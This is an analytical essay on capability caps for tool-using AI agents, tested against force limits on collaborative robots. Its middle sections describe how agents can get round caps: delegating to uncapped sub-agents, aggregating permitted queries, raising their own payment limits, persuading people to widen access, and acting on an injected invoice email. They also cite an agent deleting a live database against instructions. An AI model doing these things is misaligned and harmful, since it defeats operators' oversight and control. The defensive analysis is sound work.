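# Hard capability caps on AI agents that use tools, tested against the record of force-limited robots

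## What a capability cap is and what changes when an AI system can act

A capability cap is a limit meant to make some outcome impossible for an AI system, whatever anyone tells it and whatever it tries to do. The usual alternative is to train a model to decline harmful requests, but that training fails whenever somebody finds a wording that gets past it. A cap is attractive because it doesn't depend on how a request is worded. A model that never learned how to grow a dangerous virus can't explain the procedure to anyone. That reasoning fits a model that only answers questions in text. Many models now also search the web, run programs, spend money and hand work to other models, which makes it much less clear what a cap on the model limits.

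*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty. The researchers trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The models had little knowledge of the removed material, but they answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model with a web search tool could find such a passage itself.

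The filter still limits the model somewhat. With the search tool switched off, the model still lacks the knowledge that was filtered out, and a web search can't find a fact that nobody has published. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search engine could read the same passage unaided, so the model may not contribute much. That argument is convincing for a single fact that one can look up, but less so when the work lies in finding forty papers, reading them and reconciling them. The filter can no longer determine the outcome by itself, because the outcome now depends on what the search engine returns.

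### Caps and behavioural safeguards

The EA Forum's *Capability control method*, a short reference entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes restrictions on what an AI can do from restrictions on what it wants to do. A behavioural safeguard leaves the ability in place and affects whether the system uses it. Examples are a trained refusal and an instruction never to discuss a subject. A monitor, a separate program that reads the model's output and raises an alarm, is also a behavioural safeguard, because an output it misjudges still goes through. As a rough test, a limit is a cap if the outcome can't happen even when the system tries as hard as it can to produce it and a skilled user helps.

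The bluntest cap is to use less compute in training. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and several laws use it to identify the most powerful models. A developer might stop at a trillion trillion operations despite having the money and chips for ten times as many. This makes the model weaker at everything, including both chemistry homework and chemical weapons. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more targeted. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out suspect biology documents using a list of keywords, followed in one version by a classifier, and found no loss in unrelated abilities.

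Other methods, often called unlearning, try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested beside their filter, trains the model further so that dangerous text no longer produces the same internal activity as before, while harmless text still does. It is doubtful that this counts as a cap. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering failed within several hundred steps of further training. Knowledge that returns so quickly was probably never removed, so a method like that hides an ability and is closer to a trained refusal than its name suggests.

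A developer can also build a small or narrow model on purpose. The classifier that sorted documents for *Deep Ignorance* takes in a text and returns a probability that the content is unsafe. It cannot write a sentence, whatever input a user gives it.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far exceed human intelligence, gives an early statement of the general idea. Bostrom calls limiting a system's intellect or its information "stunting". In a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains that stunting could mean slow hardware, a small memory or data on one narrow subject. He adds that too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software, while too little lets the system overcome the handicap. Bostrom treats stunting as one form of "capability control". That class is wider than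 capability caps because it also includes methods that leave the system's abilities in place, such as incentives, which give the system reasons to cooperate, and tripwires, which shut it down when a test shows something alarming.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, raises another doubt, that a stunted system may only buy time until someone less careful builds one without limits. The guide also asks whether it helps that an AI's abilities can be at different levels. Filtering suggests that it does, at least a little, because removing one subject and leaving the rest makes the choice between dumb and dangerous less stark.

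Even so, Bostrom distrusted restrictions on data. He worried that a clever enough system that had seen only facts about peptide chemistry might work out a great deal else from hints in those facts or from first principles. That would take a superintelligence, but any model that can read can use a search tool to find information left out of its data.

### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result before choosing again. A tool is any software function or service the agent can call, such as a search engine or a payment system. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software between the model and its tools. It supplies the model's instructions and memory, runs its tool calls and applies any checks the operator has written.

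Suppose a shop lets an agent handle complaints, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness passes the message to the model along with the shop's instructions and a description of two tools, one for looking up orders and one for paying refunds. The model writes a line such as

`look_up_order(order=4471)`

and so far nothing has happened outside the model, which has produced a short piece of text. The harness recognises the line as a tool call and sends the request to the shop's database. It does so under a credential, which is a password, key or token that ties a request to an account. The database returns the record: one lamp, 38 euros, delivered on Tuesday. The harness adds the record to the text in front of the model, and the model now writes

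`issue_refund(order=4471, amount=38)`

The harness forwards this to the payment company using the shop's key. Thirty-eight euros leave the shop's account, a confirmation comes back, and the model writes the customer a polite reply.

The model only wrote text. The key allowed the money to move, and the amount depended on the key's permissions, meaning what the payment company lets its holder do. If the key allows refunds of any size, a mistake by the model or a trick by the customer can send 38,000 euros as easily as 38. A smaller model would be no safer in this respect, because it would only need to fill in a number.

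Danaher's summary for the IEET divides an AI into a sensor that takes in information, a processor that works on it, and an actuator that acts on the world. According to the summary, an AI with the right actuators could conceivably perform any sort of action. A search engine is a sensor, and a refund function is an actuator. Restricting hardware speed and memory limits only the processor, so an operator can still add sensors and actuators in an afternoon.

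An agent can also delegate part of a task. The shop's agent might send the customer's photograph to another model and ask whether the crack looks like shipping damage. That second model, a sub-agent, runs in its own loop, possibly with different tools and a different key, and a cap built into the shop's first model does not limit it. The agent can also delegate to a copy of the same model or to a person in the warehouse.

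A model's effective power is everything it can bring about with its tools, permissions and helpers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reason similarly about catastrophic harm in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They trace a system's effects to its abilities, the actions open to it, the people who use it and the safeguards around it. Of these four factors, only the abilities belong to the model.

### Where a limit can sit

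An intrinsic cap is part of the model itself, like the missing biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. It is hard to imagine one for the shop, because a model unable to write a number above 50 would be useless for most other work. An interface limit applies when the agent calls a tool, and separate software enforces it. For example, the harness rejects any refund above 50 euros. An environment limit is part of whatever the agent acts on. For example, no matter who or what makes the request, the payment company pays out no more than 500 euros a day from the shop's account.

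The 50-euro check covers only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a command line, and the shop's payment key is in a file it can read, the agent can send a request straight to the payment company and the check never runs. Twenty separate refunds of 50 euros would also pass the check. The daily ceiling limits the loss to 500 euros in both cases, but it protects only that one account, and only if somebody has set it.

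An intrinsic cap stays with the model wherever it runs. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because their developer has no control over the harness or the accounts that other people connect to them. That is a large part of why O'Brien and colleagues worked on the training data. For a model that stays on its developer's own servers, they suggest combining the filtered training data with a separate database of dual-use material, which the model could consult only on behalf of trusted users. The filter would keep the knowledge out of the model, but the binding limit for an untrusted user would be the database's access rules, which are part of the environment.

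### Force-limited robots as a test case

Factory engineers have lived with a similar arrangement for years. A force-limited robot, commonly called a "cobot" (for collaborative robot), is a robot arm designed to keep contact with a person below set limits of force and pressure. *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "cobot" to a 1996 paper, where it meant a passive device that guides a movement while a person supplies the push. It now covers powered arms that work in the same space as people. Conventional industrial robots often stand in safety cages, away from the workers whose judgement and flexibility would complement their strength. Doing without the cage also saves floor space and money, and the International Federation of Robotics' *How robots work alongside humans* recommends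 cobots partly because a factory can put them straight into an existing production area. However, EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, notes that cobots exert less force, carry less, reach less far and move more slowly than traditional robots. The limit comes partly from weak motors and partly from sensors that detect contact with a person and make the arm stop or back away.

Force-limited robots are a fair test because the maker sells a general-purpose arm with no set job. Someone else later attaches the end-effector, which is the gripper, blade or screwdriver at the end of the arm, and chooses the workpiece, the program and the place. An AI developer is in much the same position when a customer connects a model to a payment system. EU-OSHA lists the weight, shape, sharpness and movement of tools as hazards in their own right, and it describes safety in terms of the collaborative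 application, which is the robot, end-effector, workpiece, program and workplace together. Robots are the easier case in two respects. An engineer can measure an arm's force in newtons with a sensor, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI capability has no agreed scale. An ordinary robot arm also doesn't look for a way round its limit, as a capable agent may. So if a limit on the bare arm fails to carry over to the arm with a blade on it, that is evidence against caps on models. Success with robots would be weaker evidence for them.

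There are many cobots to learn from. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, puts the stock of industrial robots of all types at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. An earlier infographic, the International Federation of Robotics' *Collaborative Robots*, counted 57,040 new cobots in 2023, or 10.5 percent of the market, and Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* gives a share of nearly 12 percent for 2024. If that share held, factories installed roughly 70,000 cobots in 2025. North American buyers seem keener on them. *Collaborative Robots Expand Market Presence* reports that cobots made up 16.1 percent of the robots ordered there in the first nine months of 2025 but only 9.4 percent of the money spent, which fits a smaller and cheaper machine. Many cobots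 still work in the same room as people more often than they work with them on the same task.

Agents are harder to count because an agent is a running process without a serial number, and a company can start a thousand copies and stop them hours later. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues described agents as increasingly popular, often with search tools attached. By late 2026, agents are an ordinary way to use the leading models, and several often run at once.

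## Theory of when a limit on one part limits the whole system

A carpenter can build things with a table saw that she couldn't build with a hand saw, even though her skill is the same. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made this comparison in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper on rules for the most capable AI models, to show that better tools can improve the combined system of model and tools while the model itself hardly changes. They listed tool use, along with further training and better prompts, as a way for a model to gain abilities after release, so a developer who tests only the model without tools may miss some of those abilities. They also thought the effect might grow, because most tools in 2023 suited human users, and companies might start designing them for models.

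The comparison covers several effects that are easier to judge apart.

### Four ways past a cap on the model

The simplest way around a limit on one part is substitution, in which a tool does what the model can't. A small model that gets long multiplication wrong can copy the two numbers into a calculator. The model is no better at arithmetic, but the system gets the right answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers got around the biology filter in much the same way, by giving the model a passage containing the answer.

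In amplification, a short command has a large effect. An agent can delete a database with one line of text because the database software carries out the deletion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a coding system that wiped an entire live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. A weaker model might even be more dangerous, since it is more likely to send such a command by mistake.

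Aggregation happens when many permitted acts add up to something that nobody permitted. Imagine a payroll database that gives out the average salary of any group of five or more people but never a single salary. An agent asks for the average of a ten-person team and gets £41,000. It then asks for the average without one of the women and gets £40,000. Her salary must be ten times £41,000 minus nine times £40,000, which is £50,000. Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned this kind of inference in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on controlling who may use what in a shared computer.

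An agent can get around a cap by delegating the work to another agent that doesn't have it. For example, a model trained to be unable to write computer code could still describe a program in plain English, send the description to a second model that can write code, and run the result. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes chains of delegation as common practice. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, splits a task among sub-agents, which may delegate parts of it again.

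### Effective power and a bound on harm

All four mechanisms work through the parts of effective power that lie outside the model. In symbols,

$$E = f(M, T, P)$$

Here $M$ is what the model can do unaided, $T$ is the set of tools it can call, including helpers, and $P$ is its permissions.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* treats tools and permissions separately because neither is much use alone. An agent may be able to open a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site. If $f$ were a plain overlap, as these examples suggest, an action would happen only if the model could ask for it, a tool could carry it out and the permissions allowed it. Shrinking any one of the three would then shrink $E$, and an intrinsic cap would always bind.

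That picture is wrong about $M$, because a tool's output is added to the text the model reads and may supply what the model lacked. Tools seldom grant permissions this way, unless the agent can read a file that contains a password.

An operator usually wants a number, and it is possible to get one without knowing $f$. Let $n_i$ be the largest number of calls that the agent, its copies and its helpers can together make to tool $i$ in an hour. Let $h_i$ be the most harm that one call to that tool can do. The total harm $H$ in the hour then satisfies

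$$H \le \sum_i n_i h_i$$

provided that every effect passes through a counted tool, that harms add, and that no call can change the limits.

The proof assumes that every effect passes through a counted tool and that harms add, so the total harm done in the hour is the sum of the harm each call does separately. Each call to tool $i$ does at most $h_i$ harm, and there are at most $n_i$ such calls. No call can alter either limit, so both still hold at the end of the hour.

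The model's ability, $M$, does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same even for a model far cleverer than its operator, and nobody has to predict what the model will try. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells software of this kind, makes the practical version of this argument in *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026). If a rule enforced outside the agent allows one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the operator can work out the most that refunds could cost, whatever instructions an attacker slips into the agent's text. Brooker also gives a sample rule that allows any refund below 500 but doesn't limit the number of refunds. It fixes $h$ but not $n$, so by itself it doesn't cap the total.

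The total loss possible under a cap on each payment depends on how many copies of the agent are running. Suppose a company's agents pay small suppliers, separate software refuses any payment above £50, and each copy of the agent can make 100 payment calls an hour. One copy can lose at most £5,000 an hour. With the same £50 cap, the maximum rises to £100,000 an hour for 20 copies and £5 million for 1,000.

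If the bank pays out no more than £500 a day from the account that all the copies share, the company can lose at most £500 a day, whether it runs one copy or a thousand. Twenty copies paying at full speed would reach that limit after ten payments, in about 18 seconds, and the bank would refuse the rest. The limit holds because the bank counts every copy's payments together, at the shared account. Applying the hourly limit of 100 calls to the whole account, instead of to each copy, would also have kept the loss to £5,000 an hour. Under a daily limit, £1,000 could still leave the account within a minute, if £500 is paid just before midnight and £500 just after.

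### How each condition can fail

Requiring every effect to pass through a counted tool is a form of what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so turning off a payment check for ten minutes during an update breaks it. The system must also reliably identify who sent each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since.

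Agents make that last worry more pressing. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a paper on permissions for chains of agents, points out that a sub-agent may wake and pick up a queued job after someone has cancelled the agent that added it. A cancellation therefore has to cover all the work already waiting.

An agent can also cause effects that the counter does not record, because people act on what it writes. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that read-only access to a database prevents direct changes, but harm can still follow if people act on the output or it goes to a system with wider permissions. For example, if an agent that can only read invoices writes "invoice 212 approved, pay today" in its summary and a clerk pays £9,000, the count of payments by agents is still zero. Brooker acknowledges in a footnote that tools can also have side effects of their own, but he thinks cloud services have mostly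 dealt with this already because their designers assume that customers may be hostile.

The condition that harms add holds for money but not for secrets. In the payroll example, each average is harmless by itself, so the separate harms sum to zero, but together the averages reveal the salary.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version. He represents abilities as points and writes rules of the form "these abilities together give that one". Let $u_1$ be reading the customer file, $u_2$ sending email outside the company, and $f$ the forbidden result, a leaked customer file. The only rule is

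$$\{u_1, u_2\} \rightarrow f$$

One agent has $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and neither can reach anything else alone. Each passes a safety check, but together they can leak the file. No check on single agents, however careful, could reveal this, because the danger arises only when the two are combined.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He also reports that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections included a step that needed two or more earlier abilities at once. Joint dependence is therefore common, but most such steps are presumably harmless, like a booking that needs both a flight price and a visa check. The share of dangerous combinations could be far smaller.

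In his model, any part of a safe set of abilities is also safe, so taking a tool away never creates a danger. An operator who has a list of the smallest dangerous combinations can quickly check any team of agents against it. Testing one combination is quick, but compiling the list is hard because the number of possible combinations doubles with every ability added. With the list, the operator can repair the bound on harm by assigning a harm to each dangerous combination as well as to each single call.

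Saltzer and Schroeder supply a test for the condition that no call can change the limits. To answer the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", one checks first whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

Their simplest hardware design shows how the chain can end. A register holds the start and length of the stretch of memory that a program may use, and a separate circuit checks every memory reference against it. A program that could rewrite the register would have no limit, so the machine accepts a new value only when a certain bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only through an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the supervisor, the trusted program in charge, so O'Hara's program never runs with the bit on.

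Few payment accounts separate the power to pay from the power to change the limit this clearly. If the credential an agent uses to pay suppliers also gives access to the account settings, the agent can raise its limit from £500 to £50,000 and then pay. *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly warns that agents that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can widen their own permissions. It adds that a capable system may persuade a badly informed person to widen them. Anyone who can raise the limit is therefore part of the mechanism, since persuading that person is a way to change it. For such cases, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a lock with two keys held by different people, so that deceiving one person isn't enough.

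### The confused deputy

A check on every request still fails if it tests for the wrong thing. Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, gave the standard example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In the late 1970s, a company called Tymshare rented out time on its computers. One of the programs it offered was a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into something the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing records.

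The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging notes, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing data.

The operating system had checked the request, and its rules allowed it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the user. The compiler needed Tymshare's authority to write statistics and should have used only the user's to write debugging notes, but it had no way to mark which one a request relied on. Its code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare widened the compiler's permissions.

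Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user can hand the compiler a ticket for her own file, but she has none for the billing file. Programmers call these tickets "capabilities", which in this sense does not refer to how able a program is.

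Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, would also have helped. It gives each program only the permissions its job requires. The compiler needed to write statistics to one file, but Tymshare had given it a whole directory. In the bound on harm, least privilege removes some tools from the sum and lowers $h_i$ for the rest.

The same failure is easy to produce with an agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it using a set $R$ of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent is a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and $R$ contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent answers because it has access for administrative work.

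*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a longer example in which the attacker is an outsider. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The sub-agent has a valid key, so the payment service accepts the request. The attacker has no account or key, and a cap on the abilities of either the attacker or the first agent would have made no difference.

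Hardy's tickets are a weaker remedy for agents than they were for the compiler. Fixed code determined which ticket the compiler used for which file, but an agent's model reads instructions and documents as one stream of text, so *DelegateGuard* treats any agent that has read a tool's output as hostile by default. If an agent holds two tickets, a sentence in an invoice may get it to present the wrong one. A programmer could have checked every place where the compiler wrote a file. An agent's tool calls can't be listed in advance because, as *Bounded Agents* notes, their sequence takes shape only while the agent runs.

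An agent that reads strangers' email is safer without a payment ticket. Where an agent must pay, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that fixed software should compare each proposed payment with the operator's rules, even if the payment system already has cryptographic proof of the customer's consent. A stranger who deceives the sub-agent can still spend only what the sub-agent's permissions allow, so the £500 ceiling limits the harm from a deceived agent as well as a faulty one.

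### What an intrinsic cap still does

These arguments favour limits outside the model, but they are weaker against intrinsic caps than they may seem, because a tool needs a competent user. A laboratory robot, for example, is little use to a model that can't tell a failed experiment from a successful one.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a system's capabilities as having an absolute limit, with tools helping to determine how close the system gets to it. That sounds like the opposite of the carpenter comparison, in which tools raise what the whole system can do. Each description fits some tools. A calculator performs the entire missing step, so a model that can't do arithmetic can use it, whereas a search engine may return forty papers that the model still has to judge. An intrinsic cap therefore holds as long as no available tool supplies the missing skill, and experiments are needed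 to find out how often one does. Another model is the most worrying tool for such a cap, since it can supply almost any skill.

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (2026) that being unable to do something can make a partner easier to trust. A family's babysitter would rather look after a child who can't pick locks. A company might prefer a human accountant to a brilliant AI system if it is sure that the human can't hack its accounts but isn't sure about the AI. Grace also argues that people trust one another's honesty partly because most of them can't fully control their faces, and that nobody would have much reason to rely on the past behaviour of a system that could switch between entirely different personalities.

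This is a good argument for leaving out some abilities, especially hacking, but it holds only if the agent really lacks the ability and continues to lack it. An accountant who can't hack can still hire someone who can, though that takes money and leaves witnesses, while an agent may be able to get the hacking done with one tool call.

Interface limits are only as good as the list of tools they are based on. The sum in the bound has a term for each tool the operator knows about, so it leaves out the harm a forgotten tool could do, which could be large. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should refuse anything not expressly allowed would block a forgotten tool, but not one the operator allowed without understanding what it can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, recommends analysing the actions a system can carry out instead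 of its particular tools. One of its examples is a connector to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. The connector is a single entry on a list of tools, but it lets an agent both read proposed changes and make changes itself.

An intrinsic cap needs no such list. A model that can't plan a network intrusion can't plan one through any connector, including those nobody has built yet, unless the connector leads to something that can. Brooker would still put the limit outside the agent, because people want agents for their flexibility, and limits on what an agent can think reduce that flexibility without giving strong guarantees. His argument is convincing for a company that controls its own gateway, but it offers little to the developer of an open-weight model.

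### The overlap problem

Wherever a limit sits, it needs room between the work that people want and the harm that they fear. Let $u$ be the power that the useful work requires and $d$ the least power that can do unacceptable harm. A cap $c$ succeeds only if

$$u \le c < d$$

If $d$ is no greater than $u$, any cap low enough to prevent the harm also prevents the work. A robot arm that holds a knife is in this position, because a force that cuts meat also cuts a hand. The paying agent is in the same position if honest invoices run to £400 and the company can't afford to lose £400.

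Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe an extreme case in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. MegaSyn, a program that proposes molecules for new drugs, normally penalises those likely to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed the penalty by swapping a 1 and a 0. Within a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the program generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. MegaSyn uses the same ability to avoid toxic molecules as to find them, so here $u$ and $d$ are equal.

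Most cases are less extreme, and Anderljung and Hazell weigh them using the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on legitimate use. (Their prose inverts this second ratio, but their formula and examples need it in this direction.) If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

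Suppose a model has 1,000 legitimate uses worth one unit each and one misuse that does 500 units of harm. The Value Ratio is 0.5. A cap that removes the ability altogether stops the misuse and every legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.5. It prevents 500 units of harm and loses 1,000 units of value. A filter that stops the misuse nine times in ten and blocks 9 percent of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 10, so the product is 5. It prevents 450 units of harm on average and loses 90 units of value.

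Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on capability to score badly on this measure, because they apply long before any harm occurs. A developer deciding what a model may know can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network will come from an attacker or from the network's own security staff. Someone who sees the output, or what a person then does with it, has more evidence. Anderljung and Hazell still favour restrictions on capability where later measures would come too late, as with nuclear weapons, or where the possible harm is very large. They also accept them where hardly any honest use would suffer, as with an app that undresses people in photographs.

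For toxic molecules, they suggest keeping the model on its owner's servers, blocking results above a set toxicity, and letting approved researchers apply for access. They think measures outside AI probably matter more, such as having custom chemical manufacturers screen their customers' orders. Designing a medicine takes the same ability as designing a poison, but legitimate and harmful uses barely overlap at the ordering stage, because very few honest customers order the ingredients of a nerve agent.

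Moving the limit downstream, to an agent's tools and permissions, doesn't always create a gap between the capability a task needs and the capability that can do serious harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends restricting tools and permissions to what a task strictly needs, but acknowledges that society may not always want such restrictions because they also make a system less useful. An agent that pays small suppliers can work under a £500 payment ceiling, but one that manages a large company's cash has to be able to move millions, which means it could also send millions to the wrong account.

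## How robot safety standards set force limits and what the limits apply to

Engineers who build robots to work beside people also need a gap between useful and harmful power, but they can measure both. They can work out how hard an arm must push to do its job, and since 2016 they have had agreed figures for how hard it may push against a person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the figures in *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification usually called ISO/TS 15066. ISO described collaboration between people and robots as a developing field and expected the figures to change in later editions.

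ISO/TS 15066 covers four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. A person can steer the arm by hand, the arm can stand still while somebody is near, or sensors can make it slow down and stop as somebody approaches. Force-limited robots use the fourth method, power and force limiting, in which the arm keeps moving near people and is allowed to bump into them as long as the bump stays below set limits.

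### From pain to newtons

ISO took its limits from a table that also appears in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. The table gives a force limit in newtons (one newton is about the weight of a small apple) for each of 12 body regions, and a pressure limit in newtons per square centimetre for each of 29 points on the body.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the university medical centre in Mainz. Researchers pressed a blunt metal surface against 100 people and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limit for each point on the body is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the people had begun to feel pain by that pressure. The force limits come from a survey of 180 publications and are meant to keep any injury below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which covers minor injuries.

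The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away. In free contact ("transient" in the specification), the body part can recoil, so the force lasts only a moment. In clamped contact ("quasi-static"), something traps the body part, such as a table or another part of the robot. For most of the body, the limits for free contact are twice those for clamped contact. DGUV considers this cautious because the literature generally supports a factor greater than two.

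| Body region | Clamped force limit (N) | Clamped pressure limit (N/cm²) | Limits in free contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | No increase |
| Face | 65 | 110 | No increase |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | Double |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | Double |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | Double |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | Double |

A robot arm weak enough to press safely on a hand may be too strong to press on a face. DGUV wants workplaces laid out so that the robot can't reach anyone's head. Where clamping can't be entirely prevented, it allows only a person's arms and hands to be clamped. So even with no tool attached, a robot arm's safety depends partly on where people stand and lean.

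The robotics researchers Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) object that the pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066 don't reflect the potential for injury, which is what a risk assessment needs. But a limit based on pain is probably on the safe side for blunt contact, since pressing on a hand usually hurts well before it does damage.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's programmer sets its speed, so a force limit is of little use until someone converts it into a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple model for doing this in free contact. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses joined by a spring, which represents the give of skin and flesh.

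If the two masses meet at speed $v$, the energy that goes into the spring is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $\mu$ is the effective mass of the pair. A spring of stiffness $k$ squeezed by a distance $x$ stores $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$. Setting these equal gives $x = v\sqrt{\mu/k}$. The force in the spring is $kx$, so the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$$

with

$$\frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}, \qquad m_r = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

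Here $F$ is the peak force in newtons, $v$ is the speed of the robot relative to the person in metres per second, and $k$ is the stiffness of the body part in newtons per metre. The robot's effective mass is $m_r$ and the body part's is $m_h$, both in kilograms. $M$ is the total mass of the arm's moving parts, and $m_L$ is the mass of the load.

ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 safety standard for robot arms, defines payload as the mass of everything attached to the arm, including the tool (the end-effector) and the workpiece. Using the formula to find a safe speed for an arm therefore requires knowing what the arm will carry.

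For a hand, the specification gives $m_h$ as 0.6 kg and $k$ as 75 newtons per millimetre, which is 75,000 newtons per metre. The force limit in free contact is 280 N, twice the clamped limit of 140 N. Kirschner and colleagues put $m_r$ at 10.87 kg for the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots. The effective mass of the pair is then 0.569 kg, and the highest permissible speed is

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.569 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.36 \text{ m/s}$$

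A clamped hand can't recoil, so it behaves like part of the surface behind it. Treating $m_h$ as infinite represents this and makes $\mu$ equal to $m_r$. The 280 N limit still applies to the brief peak at impact, but any force that persists must stay below 140 N. The permissible speed falls to about 0.31 m/s. The table also shows the effect of adding a tool and workpiece weighing 5 kg.

| Contact with the hand | Added load | Effective mass $\mu$ (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
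|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 0.569 | 1.36 |
| Free | 5 kg | 0.578 | 1.34 |
| Clamped | None | 10.87 | 0.31 |
| Clamped | 5 kg | 15.87 | 0.26 |

Kirschner and colleagues list slightly lower, rounded speeds for the unloaded arm, 1.25 m/s in free contact and 0.28 m/s in clamped contact.

The load hardly matters in free contact with a hand, because the hand is so light that it bounces away from a heavy arm much as it does from a very heavy one. Even an infinite load would lower the permissible speed only to 1.32 m/s. The load matters more for a person's back, which is heavier. With the specification's values for the back (a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 35 N/mm and a force limit of 420 N), the same 5 kg load lowers the permissible speed in free contact from 0.77 to 0.67 m/s.

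When a hand is clamped, the arm's load has a considerable effect on the peak force. Suppose a technician sets the bare arm to 0.31 m/s and a colleague later fits the 5 kg tool without changing the speed. The predicted peak rises from 280 N to 338 N, and the arm no longer meets the limit.

In this example, the wording of ISO/TS 15066 affects the speed more than the tool does. Under its opening definitions, contact is free if the body part can recoil and clamped if it can't, but later definitions add how long the force lasts. Many robots back away as soon as they detect a collision. If one briefly traps a hand against a table, the contact is clamped under the opening definitions but too short to be clamped under the later ones. Kirschner and colleagues quote a white paper from TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company, in which contact of up to half a second counts as free if the person can withdraw afterwards.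 A programmer who follows that advice may use the hand's own mass and arrive at 1.36 m/s, more than four times the speed for a hand that can't recoil.

Real forces can also differ from the formula's predictions, and DGUV tells robot installers to measure the forces and pressures unless they already have reliable experience of them.

### What the shape of the tool does

The calculation so far has assumed a blunt contact. Pressure is force divided by area, so the same force can be harmless or dangerous depending on the contact area. A force of 280 N spread over 1 cm², roughly the area of a fingertip, produces a pressure of 280 N/cm², which is below the hand's free-contact limits of 380 to 600 N/cm². Over 0.1 cm², about the area of a small screwdriver's tip, it produces 2,800 N/cm², more than four times the highest of those limits. To stay within them, the screwdriver could press with no more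 than 38 to 60 N, depending on which part of the hand it hit.

A robot arm can't measure contact area from its motors. A force sensor in its joints registers 280 N whether the tool is a rubber pad or a screwdriver, so a force limit set for the pad still allows the same force after someone swaps in the screwdriver, even though the pressure is higher. According to DGUV, clamping of the hands and lower arms determines the design of most systems, and pressure is usually the critical quantity because tools and workpieces have edges. If slowing the robot and lowering its force setting don't reduce the pressure enough, DGUV tells the designer to change the hardware, for example with padding, larger surfaces or an elastic gripper.

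A padded robot still needs a force limit, because a large soft surface can press hard enough to harm deeper tissue or knock someone over while the pressure on the skin stays low. An application therefore has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit.

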